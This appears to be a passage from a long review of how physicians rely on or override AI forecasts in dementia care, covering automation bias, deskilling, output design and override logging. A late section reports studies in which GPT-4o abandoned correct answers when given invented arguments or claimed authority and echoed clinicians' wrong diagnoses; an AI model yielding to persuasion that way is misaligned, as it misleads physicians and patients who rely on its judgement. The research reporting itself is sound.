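A neurologist could use a formula to combine a model's forecast with their own, but in a busy clinic most physicians will look at the output and either change their minds or not. Researchers have studied this reaction mainly in diagnosis. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, which reviews 140 studies published up to October 2025, found that most measured how well people did the assigned task rather than what happened to patients. The evidence comes from studies using scans, written cases and hotel reviews, so some of it may not hold for dementia forecasts.

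### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

A physician can rely on a model's advice too much or too little. Automation bias is following a machine's advice when one's own evidence should have led to a different decision. The neurologist of the 72-year-old woman with amnestic MCI would show it by accepting the model's flag despite knowing that she took a sedative before her memory test. Algorithm aversion is discounting a model's advice despite knowing that the model is more accurate. If a model had clearly outperformed neurologists on patients like her, the neurologist would show algorithm aversion by ignoring its flag out of a dislike of software.

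It is hard to tell from a medical record whether a neurologist rejected a model's flag for a good reason or from habit, because the note may be the same in both cases. To tell the difference, researchers need cases with known answers and the physician's opinion from before seeing the model's advice.

In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini pooled six studies in which more than 300 medical professionals judged knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings or endoscopy videos. Each participant recorded a diagnosis, saw the advice of a simulated AI that was right about 80% of the time in most of the studies, and then gave a final answer. When the advice contradicted their diagnosis, participants kept their own answer 72% of the time.

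The odds that Cabitza and colleagues report imply that participants who were right at first switched to a wrong answer roughly one time in six when given wrong advice, and that those who were wrong at first kept their answer about two times in three despite correct advice. Accuracy still rose by a few percentage points, but it would have risen further if participants had followed the advice more often.

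This stubbornness may not come from an aversion to algorithms. People also tend to discount advice from other people, and in two of the six studies the simulated AI was less accurate than the average participant, so some reluctance to follow it was reasonable.

The same physician can easily trust a model too much in one case and too little in another. A neurologist who is unsure about one patient may accept whatever the model predicts, then dismiss a warning that deserved attention because she is convinced that depression explains another patient's scores. This would do little harm if physicians were unsure only when they were likely to be wrong. In PredictND, however, rising confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, and 27 of the clinicians' 56 changed forecasts were mistakes.

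Studies in real clinics don't always find a measurable effect in either direction. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* examined whether physicians copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A program distinguished the notes of assisted physicians from those of unassisted ones little better than chance. The researchers take this as evidence against uncritical copying, but the result would be the same if the physicians had ignored the chatbot's assessments.

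### Deliberately wrong advice

The most direct test of automation bias is to give physicians advice that the experimenters know to be wrong. NEJM Clinician summarises such a trial with 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers randomly assigned them to receive suggestions that were either error-free or contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% consulted the chatbot, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

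Wrong advice still swayed physicians who had taken the course. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped anyway. Written cases also make wrong advice harder to resist, because a physician can't ask the patient another question.

Experience may help clinicians resist a model's wrong advice. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, asked 21 clinicians to judge whether children described in real records had autism. Each clinician judged four cases, two of them with help from a program, and the researchers included cases that the program got wrong. When the advice was wrong, trainees were never right, while fully trained clinicians were right 67% of the time. But the published percentages imply that only ten decisions involved wrong advice, four by trainees and six by the others, so this difference is weak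 evidence. Clinicians' confidence was high whether or not the program was right.

Leroy and colleagues found no overall benefit from the program either. The clinicians were right in 57% of cases with it and 67% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects physicians' reasoning, reports that readers' accuracy in mammography also fell sharply when an AI's suggestions were wrong. Sánchez notes that most evidence of harm comes from small or non-randomised studies. Such experiments are also a poor guide to how often harm occurs in practice, because the researchers decide how often the advice is wrong.

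### Radiologists' overrides in practice

Hospital records can show how often physicians override a model when real patients are involved. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines software that looks for blood clots in the lung (pulmonary embolism) on CT scans. A large academic hospital system introduced the software between 2019 and 2022, and its radiologists then read 62,915 scans with the software's help.

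The radiologists' readings matched the software's on 96.7% of the scans. On average, a radiologist rejected 16% of the software's positive readings but diagnosed a clot in only 3% of the scans it had marked negative. Because about nine scans in ten were negative, the two kinds of override were almost equally common, at 1.7% and 1.6% of all scans.

Radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive readings in the first year but only 12% by the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't say whether the radiologists had learned that the software was usually right or had stopped checking it carefully. Patients' death rates stayed roughly the same after the rollout. That is evidence against a disaster, but death rates are too crude a measure to settle the matter. Some radiologists still rejected half of the positive readings while others accepted nearly all, so a patient's diagnosis could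 depend on who was on duty.

To see how the disagreements turned out, the researchers looked at patients who had a second scan within 30 days. The table gives the counts implied by the researchers' percentages.

| Disagreement on the first scan | Patients rescanned | Radiologist saw a clot on the second scan | Neither saw a clot on the second scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist diagnosed a clot, software did not | 48 | 22 (46%) | 26 (54%) |
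| Software flagged a clot, radiologist rejected it | 26 | 9 (35%) | 17 (65%) |

The same disagreement recurred in 15 of the 48 patients in the first row and in none of the 26 in the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe overruling a negative reading as the more persistent kind of override. Persistence doesn't show that the radiologists were right, since the software could have missed the same clot twice or the radiologists could have made the same mistake twice. Judged by the second scan, the radiologists were right more often when they rejected a positive reading (65%) than when they overruled a negative one (46%), though with so few patients the difference could be due to chance.

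The second scan isn't a good test of the first diagnosis. Treatment can dissolve a clot within a month, so a clear scan doesn't prove that the first diagnosis was wrong, and a clot on the second scan may have formed after the first. Only 3.8% of patients had a second scan, and their physicians presumably had a reason to order it. Overrides of a five-year forecast will be even harder to score than overrides of a diagnosis that can be checked on a scan within weeks.

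### Whether two judges beat the better one

A model's advice may lead physicians to make some mistakes and avoid others. Whether the advice is worthwhile depends on what it is compared with, because a physician using the model may do better than the physician alone but worse than the model alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI help did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

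The average covers two opposite results. The combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 when people alone were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. One of the experiments included two tasks on which the AI was right 73% of the time. People sorting photographs of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time.

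In more than 95% of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person made the final decision. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. A person who can barely tell a fake review from a real one, for example, has little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

The same problem appears with generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on it. People performed 0.53 standard deviations better with AI help than without it, but people and AI together performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone, which is necessary to tell whether adding a person helped or hurt.

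In 2025, Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, they found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that clinicians and AI together outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. The combination did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI finished first and handed the case to the other.

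In a randomised trial described by Sánchez, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians gained almost nothing from access to a model that scored much higher than they did. However, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance.

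Part of the trouble may be that experiments give people no chance to learn when the AI is reliable. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Typically, participants did about 30 tasks in one session and never found out whether their answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions that gave this feedback. Human–AI combinations did slightly better than the better partner alone in those conditions (by 0.12), but worse without feedback (by 0.17).

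The contrast was sharper when the AI explained its answers. Explanations were associated with a gain of 0.30 when people received feedback and a loss of 0.31 when they didn't. The loss is well supported, but the gain could be zero, since its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. No experiment deliberately varied feedback, so Berger and colleagues compared experiments that may also have differed in other ways. Their idea is still plausible, because a person who never learns which explanations led to right answers can only judge how convincing they sound.

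### The case for leaving the physician out

The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue from such results that a physician who can correct a superior AI will make care worse. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026.

They claim that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at questioning patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. They expect the gap to widen, because AI is improving while physicians who rely on it may lose skill. Citing the finding that people and AI together do worse than AI alone when the AI is consistently better than people, they conclude that AI alone will give the best care for such tasks. They expect it to be ready for some of them by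 2030.

Emanuel explained the last step in an interview with Southwick (2026), *Ezekiel Emanuel*. If an AI is right 99.9% of the time, a physician who overrides it will mostly be changing right answers. The AI makes one mistake in 1,000 cases, so a physician who finds it but also overturns two correct answers has made the results worse. The essay attributes much of this to algorithm aversion, which it says appears in about 75% of studies on the subject and is strongest among highly trained experts.

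Most of the evidence that AI outperforms physicians comes from simulated cases. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists the main studies. In 159 simulated consultations, physician raters gave Google's AMIE system a favourable rating for drawing out the patient's complaint 97% of the time, compared with 50% for physicians. OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians who reviewed 302 of those cases did so in 16%. On 56 difficult cases, Microsoft's diagnostic system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians did, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In one study of real patients, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with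 more than 56 days with standard care.

Two of the authors stand to gain if the argument succeeds. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI, whose model supplies some of the evidence. This is a reason to look closely at which studies the authors chose, though it doesn't make the argument wrong, and anyone can check the studies cited. The authors acknowledge that most of the evidence is simulated and that physicians alone matched or outperformed AI in a few recent studies.

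The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US physicians, rejects the conclusion. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that physicians have to be involved because medicine means delivering care to people. He also questioned whether performing a diagnostic test counts as practising medicine. A framework the AMA published that month makes physicians responsible for combining the evidence with each patient's circumstances and goals.

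This is a good argument against replacing physicians altogether, but it doesn't refute the essay's narrower claim. A patient may need a physician to discuss what a forecast means for her and still be better off if that physician doesn't change the forecast. To support this position, Whyte would need evidence that physicians improve both the forecast and the conversation.

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji makes a more damaging criticism. He points out that decades of work on quality of care have shown that improving a measurable step doesn't necessarily improve patients' health. In a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, AI support improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans, but treatment failed just as often. Emanuel and his co-authors could reply that the Kenyan clinicians were still making the decisions, an arrangement they expect to produce disappointing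 results. But the trial shows why a high score in simulated consultations can't establish that patients would do better.

### Why a worse judge can still improve the result

Even if a model is better than the physician, using the model alone may not be best. Berger and colleagues note that statistically combining independent judgements from people and AI often beats either alone. analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study of written cases in which mixed groups did best because people and AI made different mistakes. The losses in the 2024 analysis arose mostly when a person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision.

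The table shows the difference for the same 1,000 patients at the hypothetical memory clinic, 300 of whom will develop dementia within five years. The model's predictions and the neurologist's judgements are again assumed to be independent.

| Who decides | Progressors found, of 300 | False alarms, of 700 | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurologist overrides every disagreement | 180 | 140 | 74% |
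| Model alone | 240 | 140 | 80% |
| Neurologist can cancel a flag but not add one | 144 | 28 | 82% |

A neurologist who overrides the model whenever they disagree lowers accuracy from 80% to 74%, as Emanuel and his co-authors would predict. One who only cancels the model's flags for dementia raises accuracy to 82%, because 54% of the patients whose flags the neurologist cancels will stay free of dementia. Adding flags lowers accuracy, because only 24% of the patients whom the neurologist alone expects to progress will do so.

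The gain depends on treating a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. The third arrangement misses 156 progressors, compared with the model's 60, and if a miss counts as twice as bad as a false alarm, the model alone does best of the three. To find out whether its physicians make the model's forecasts worse, a clinic therefore has to look at cancelled and added flags separately and decide how much weight to give each kind of mistake.

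### Forecasts that take years to check

The five tasks in the *JAMA* essay do not include forecasting who will decline. The argument's first premise is that the tool outperforms clinicians, but for dementia, the two performed about equally well overall in PredictND. The argument has some force when the tool's score is very low, because the tool did better than clinicians in those cases.

An AI that is right 99.9% of the time makes one mistake in 1,000 cases, while one whose forecasts are right 80% of the time makes 200. A neurologist who knows that a patient takes a sedative or was recently bereaved has a realistic chance of catching some of those 200. Physicians will have fewer mistakes to catch if the models improve, but the models' accuracy may have a limit, because some of what determines whether a person has dementia in five years hasn't happened yet.

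Getting useful feedback is a bigger difficulty for both the physician and the model's developers. Berger and colleagues warn that people learn poorly from late or unreliable results, and the results of a five-year forecast are both. The patient may move away, die of something else or improve because of treatment. One patient's outcome is also weak evidence. If the woman with a 63% risk is still well after five years, the model's flag and the neurologist's decision to accept it may still have been sound, because 37 of every 100 such patients stay well.

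Early results are misleading because they can only confirm the model's flags and refute its clearances. If a flagged patient develops dementia in the second year, the flag was right, but if she is still well, nobody can call it wrong, because three years remain. If a patient the model cleared develops dementia in the second year, the model was wrong, but if she is still well, it hasn't yet been proved right. A neurologist who learns only from early results is therefore likely to trust the flags too much and the clearances too little.

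This changes how to interpret a trend like the one among the radiologists. If neurologists rejected 30% of a new model's flags in its first year and 12% in its second, they could not have learned from completed five-year results, because none would exist yet. Published studies or a few early cases might have persuaded them, or they might have stopped checking the flags.

Developers can partly avoid the wait for outcomes by testing a model on old records whose outcomes are known. Physicians could practise forecasting on the same records and get the quick feedback that clinical work doesn't give them, although a record can't reproduce a conversation with the patient and her family.

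### Losing the skill

Physicians who come to rely on a model may get worse at making the judgement themselves, which researchers call deskilling. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the video. In one randomised trial of 685 patients, described by Sánchez, the software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

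In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors who had got used to AI performed without it. They compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the share of these colonoscopies that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

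The researchers told The Hospitalist that each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and that they had expected people with that much experience to be less affected. In a commentary quoted by Healthcare in Europe, Omer Ahmad of University College London called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling and warned of a "quiet erosion of fundamental skills".

The study can't prove that the software caused the drop, because it compared different patients at different times, and other things may have changed as well. Chance would partly explain why the fall was larger at centres that had started with higher rates, since an unusually high rate tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. The researchers also measured how many patients had adenomas found, not how many later developed cancer. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy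 among endoscopists*, a 2026 trial report, states that evidence is still scarce on whether such software improves or erodes skill over time.

Nobody has shown the same effect in dementia forecasting, but it would be much harder to notice there. An endoscopy centre can count the adenomas it finds every month, but a memory clinic that started using a model for five-year forecasts in 2027 would not have complete results for that year's patients until 2032. The clinic would also need a record of forecasts its neurologists had made without seeing the model's output, and most clinics would have no reason to keep one.

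A clinic may also have too few patients to detect a decline in its neurologists' unaided accuracy. Suppose they were right about 76% of patients before the model was introduced, as the clinicians in PredictND were, and their unaided accuracy then fell to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop by the usual statistical standard, the clinic would need about 850 patients from before the model's introduction and 850 from after it. For comparison, PredictND had 429 patients from four clinics.

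Testing neurologists on old records every year would reveal a decline sooner, at least in their skill at reading a file. Their skill at learning from conversations with patients would be harder to test, and the model can't supply what they learn that way. If that skill faded, a clinic that had once measured how much weight its neurologists' views deserved would keep giving them too much.

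## Advisory and determinative outputs

A developer or clinic chooses how a model's forecast reaches the physician, and that choice affects how easily the physician can depart from it. An advisory output informs a person who still makes the decision, while a determinative output settles what happens next, either by rule or in practice. Most designs lie between the two, and an output that a clinic calls advisory can be determinative in practice if nobody has the time or means to depart from it.

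### Seven forms for one forecast

The table lists seven forms of output, from most advisory to most determinative. All could come from the same calculation for the 72-year-old woman with amnestic MCI, whose flag implies a 63% chance of dementia within five years.

| Output | What the neurologist sees | How to depart from it | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data display | Her recall score and hippocampal volume beside those of other people her age | Nothing to depart from, because there is no forecast | Weighing the same results differently from one patient to the next |
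| Probability with an interval | "63%, interval 47% to 77%" | Form a different estimate | Reading 63% as exact |
| Probability with an inconclusive band | A percentage, or "inconclusive" if it falls in a middle range | Form a different estimate | Taking "inconclusive" to mean that she is probably well |
| Risk label | "High risk" | Find the number behind the label and question the cut-off | Treating a patient just above the cut-off like one far above it |
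| Recommended action | "Order an amyloid test" | Choose another action, and perhaps explain why | Accepting someone else's view of when a test is worthwhile |
| Default action with opt-out | A test already in the diary | Cancel the booking | Letting the booking stand through haste or inattention |
| Automatic action | A notice that the test has gone ahead, or nothing | Appeal, or get the rule changed | Repeating one mistake in every patient whom the rule doesn't suit |

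The interval in the second row assumes that the 63% comes from 38 flagged patients, 24 of whom progressed. With so few patients, the true rate for the group could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 77%. The woman's own risk could lie outside that range because of something the model didn't measure.

Each row of the table gives the neurologist less information than the one above it. A label hides the number, and a recommendation also contains an action threshold, the risk above which someone has decided that acting is better than waiting. An inconclusive band makes uncertainty more visible, but someone has to choose its width. BrainSee's developers say that a score near 50 resembles both of their reference groups, which doesn't specify how close to 50 the score must be. A wide band can leave most patients without an answer, as one from 0.2 to 0.8 on the DSI would have done in PredictND.

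### When advice settles the matter

Agreeing with software is usually quicker than disagreeing with it. Among 1,000 patients like the woman, the hypothetical model flags 380, and her neurologist would expect 208 of those to stay stable. If the clinic books a test for every flagged patient and requires a written justification for each cancellation, cancelling those 208 tests at ten minutes each would take the neurologist about 35 hours. Leaving the bookings alone would take no time, so a busy neurologist will let many of them stand.

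A model has more power still when its output determines whom the physician examines. PREDICTOM, a European research project, screens people aged 50 or over for Alzheimer's disease, starting at home. *Screening for Alzheimer’s disease in the community using an AI-driven screening platform* describes a plan to screen 4,000 people in seven countries and send only 615 of them to a clinic, 415 because their estimated risk is high and 200 because it is low. According to *Prediction of Alzheimer's disease using an AI driven screening platform*, participants answer questionnaires at home, take tests of cognition, hearing and eye movement, and provide saliva and a finger-prick blood sample. Those selected then have an MRI scan and other tests at a clinic, and established biomarker tests confirm or rule out Alzheimer's pathology.

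*Risk stratification for the enrichment of potential high‐risk groups* describes two models that sort people by dementia risk. One, built on data from UK Biobank, a large British health study, uses common risk factors to estimate a person's risk of dementia within three to five years. The other compares a person's cognitive scores with what is normal for their age. In October 2026, Predictom's *AI-Powered Screening Tool Helps Identify People at Higher Risk of Dementia* reported that adding the second model identified 28% more people as at elevated risk in the development data. The researchers have not yet checked the system against Alzheimer's biomarkers, so nobody knows how many of these additional people have the disease.

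By May 2026, 1,180 people had finished the home stage. Predictom had identified 189 as higher-risk and 202 as lower-risk, leaving 789 in neither group. It calls the system a triage tool and stresses that it doesn't diagnose. But if a patient is never referred, a physician can't overrule the result.

Suppose a health service used a gatekeeper like this in a general practice where 100 of 1,000 patients will progress, and its sensitivity and specificity were both 80%. It would refer 260 people, of whom 80 will progress, and leave out 740, of whom 20 will. The neurologist can correct the 180 false alarms among the people referred but will not see the 20 who were missed. If the woman's neurologist examined all 740 and judged independently of the model, they would find 12 of the 20, but this would take 740 more appointments and produce 144 new false alarms, a burden the gatekeeper is meant to avoid.

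The service would also struggle to detect the cases it missed, because it would have records only for the people it had examined. PREDICTOM's visits for 200 low-risk people are a safeguard against this. Even if none of them had Alzheimer's pathology, the true rate among low-risk participants could still be as high as about 1.5%, and the visits will provide less information about people with mid-range estimates, whom the plan does not select. A routine service would need to examine a similar sample, drawn at random from everyone it would otherwise leave out. It would also need to let worried patients and family doctors request an appointment regardless of the score.

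Another study from the project points to a less binding use of AI. Predictom's *What If Your MRI Knows More Than Your Doctor Can See?*, from December 2026, describes a program that used MRI measurements of blood flow to sort 418 people into those with normal cognition, MCI or dementia, with about 78% accuracy. The researchers suggest that MRI reports could one day include such indicators to help clinicians decide whom to test further. A physician who receives that report has already met the patient and can order the test regardless of the indicator. The program is not ready for use on its own, and the study didn't test whether it can predict decline.

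### Withholding uncertain answers

Developers can set a model to give no answer when its answer is likely to be wrong, a design known as selective prediction. Simulations of this design usually assume that a physician who gets no answer will decide as if there were no model. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians read real cases of acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. A patient could have more than one of these conditions.

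Each clinician handled three cases without AI and then six with it. The software showed all its predictions to about half of the clinicians. For the others, it replaced the wrong predictions with the message "the model defers to you". The table gives the results for the conditions where the prediction was wrong or withheld.

| | Without AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
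| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Conditions left untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the prediction returned unnecessary treatment to its starting level, but clinicians still missed as many conditions as when they saw wrong advice. They may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though each had ticked a box confirming that it wasn't. In an exploratory analysis, missed conditions rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such software in practice and by 2 points among those who had. The two groups also differed in age, sex and profession, so experience may not explain the difference.

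The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain some of the decline from 62%. The test also favored the software, because Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold, whereas a model in real use has to estimate which of its answers are wrong.

The rise in missed conditions is the most worrying result for a memory clinic. A neurologist who sees "inconclusive" may worry less about the patient, but in PredictND about three in ten patients with a DSI in the middle range progressed, compared with one in eleven of the rest. The display should therefore show the progression rate for inconclusive results and a next step, such as repeating a doubtful test.

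A more drastic design gives each case either to the model or to the physician. In an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. The researchers conclude that unless people can learn to avoid these mistakes, a physician with AI help will rarely be the best arrangement. Under this design, the woman's clinic would rely on the model for very low scores, which PredictND supports, and on the neurologist, who wouldn't see a score, for everyone else.

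### Graded alerts

Alerts interrupt the physician only when something seems wrong. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports on a graded version studied at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. The software checks the clinician's notes during the visit. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician may open or ignore. A red pop-up blocks the screen until the clinician acknowledges it, but the clinician doesn't have to change anything.

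In a study of 39,849 visits, physicians who reviewed a sample of the notes from the main study period judged that clinicians with the alerts made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without them. OpenAI, whose model the software used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The red alerts had little effect at first. In 35% to 40% of visits, the software's last check still produced a red result, about the same share as for clinicians whose alerts it recorded but did not display. Penda then made the software faster, coached the clinicians and told each of them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with a red result fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% for clinicians who did not see the alerts.

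The ranking made the alerts less advisory than they looked. Clinicians could dismiss a red alert, but doing so counted against them even if they had a good reason. This may have been worthwhile in Nairobi, because the advice was mostly sound. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red alerts from the later randomised trial in the same network. The experts rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 20% of cases and partly in another 57%, and the experts thought the clinician's decision was justified in 28%. However, treatment failed about as often with the software as without it, so following the advice more closely might not have made a visible difference to patients.

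A dementia flag that is right 63% of the time doesn't justify the same pressure, because ranking neurologists by how often they accept such flags would discourage them from overriding the wrong ones. Alerts are also less useful when there are too many. Penda's early version issued red alerts for gaps in the patient's history and interrupted clinicians so often that the team had to relax the criteria. A memory clinic could reserve red alerts for problems that invalidate a forecast, such as a recall score from a day when the patient had taken a sedative.

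### Explanations

Many developers add an explanation to the output, hoping it will help physicians spot the model's mistakes, but the evidence for this is discouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested an assistant that displayed suggested diagnoses, with brief reasons, throughout the consultation. Thirteen Spanish family physicians handled 260 simulated patients. With the assistant, they included the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations, compared with 62% without it, and took 11% longer. But when the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the physicians' first diagnosis was the same wrong one in 29 of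 51 consultations with the display and 19 of 47 without it. That difference could be due to chance. Because every suggestion came with reasons, the study also can't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the suggestions.

An explanation is more useful if it helps the physician check the prediction. PredictND's chart does this by showing how much the woman's flag depends on her doubtful recall score, while a fluent paragraph about typical Alzheimer's disease would give the neurologist nothing to check.

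### Who judges first

Seeing the model's forecast first may pull the neurologist's own estimate towards it. Writing down a forecast beforehand prevents this, but may not improve the final decision. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 US physicians work through written cases with a customised GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who gave their own answers first scored 75% before seeing the analysis and 82% afterwards. The difference between 85% and 82% could easily be due to chance. However, physicians who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

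The best reason for the physician to make a judgement before seeing the AI's prediction is that this gives the clinic an independent record. The clinic needs that record to decide how much weight to give the physician's view and to tell whether the prediction changed it.

The model should also produce its diagnoses before it receives the physician's, because it may repeat them, and the physician could easily mistake the repetition for confirmation. When physicians in this trial went first, the software received their answers along with the case. Everett and colleagues checked a sample of 58 cases and found that the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of these cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

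A clinician's mistaken list of diagnoses can make conversational models less accurate. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published cases. When a case came with a clinician's list of diagnoses that omitted the correct one, the models included the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The loss was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for the most resistant configurations of Gemini 3 Pro. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure recovered the lost accuracy in the three models tested this way.

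Arguing with a model has a stronger effect than just contradicting it. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave three models 308 exam-style questions about patients and then challenged their answers. GPT-4o initially answered 216 correctly. It changed only 1.4% of those answers when a single physician named a wrong answer, but 31% when the message included a plausible but invented argument for the wrong answer, and 39% when the message also claimed professional authority. Its stated confidence did not help distinguish right decisions from wrong ones, averaging 92.0 out of 100 after right decisions and 91.5 after wrong ones in one test with a supposedly infallible physician.

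Valid arguments corrected 94% of GPT-4o's initial mistakes, so a model that never changed its answer would be no better. But GPT-4o's agreement is much weaker evidence that a physician is right if the physician has argued for their answer first. If the physician doesn't share their opinion, GPT-4o will agree with them on about 70% of these questions when they are right and about 7% when they have chosen a particular wrong answer, assuming that its own mistakes fall evenly across the four wrong options. Agreement is then about nine times as likely when the physician is right. Once the physician has argued with authority, the figures become about 99% and at least 35%, so agreement is less than three times as likely when they are right.

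If the woman's neurologist tells a chatbot that depression accounts for her low scores and the chatbot then agrees, its agreement should add very little to the neurologist's confidence. Continued disagreement would deserve more attention, since GPT-4o almost never kept disagreeing after it was given a valid argument. Neither study tested the models released in late 2026, which may resist bad arguments better. The safest course is still to get the model's forecast before telling it anyone's opinion. The DSI avoids the problem because its formula doesn't take a physician's argument as an input.

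### Recording overrides

Physicians override 46% to 96% of software alerts about medicines, according to a review cited in *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). Singh and colleagues, who work at the company Altitude, argue that these overrides are valuable data because each one records what an expert preferred for a particular patient. Hospitals usually treat overrides as a failure of the software or the physicians. The paper sets out a framework and doesn't yet report results.

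The clinic's log would record the patient's condition at the time, the recommendation, whether the clinician accepted, modified or rejected it, and what the clinician did instead. It would also identify the clinician and the setting, and record what later happened to the patient. For a forecast, the clinic should add the estimate the neurologist made before seeing the output, the model version and exactly what the screen displayed. It should record agreements in the same way, because it can't tell from overrides alone how often accepted flags were wrong.

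The reason for an override determines what anyone can learn from it. The framework has five kinds, which would look like this in a memory clinic:

- The neurologist knows something that the model doesn't, such as the patient's use of a sedative. The developers may need to add an input.
- The neurologist has the same information and draws a different conclusion. This is a real disagreement about the forecast.
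- The neurologist accepts the forecast but has no time to act on it at this visit.
- A clinic protocol requires something else.
- The neurologist lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the recommended action, and may need training.

Clinicians rarely state which kind applies, so Singh and colleagues propose to infer it from patterns in the data. Asking clinicians to choose from a short list of reasons would be simpler, though a hurried neurologist may pick the first one. Acceptances can be just as hard to interpret, because a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations may not be considering them.

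In the hypothetical clinic, retraining the model as if every override corrected a mistake would teach it the neurologist's errors. The neurologist doubts 208 of the model's flags, and 96 of those patients will develop dementia. If the developers labelled all 208 as false alarms, 46% of the labels would be wrong, and the model would learn to clear patients who are going to decline. Singh and colleagues give a similar example about a heart drug. If 35 of 50 physicians reject a sound recommendation because they have never started a patient on that drug, a system that learns from their choices will stop recommending it.

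The clinic can't tell whether a neurologist was right to override a five-year forecast until the outcome is known. In the meantime, it can use the log to find missing inputs, confusing displays and neurologists who never disagree with the model. It can also run the model silently, as Penda did, to start collecting data before anyone sees a forecast.

### A design for the woman's clinic

At her clinic, the neurologist could examine each patient and write down the chance of dementia within two years and within five. The software would then calculate the DSI using only the measurements, not the neurologist's forecast or notes.

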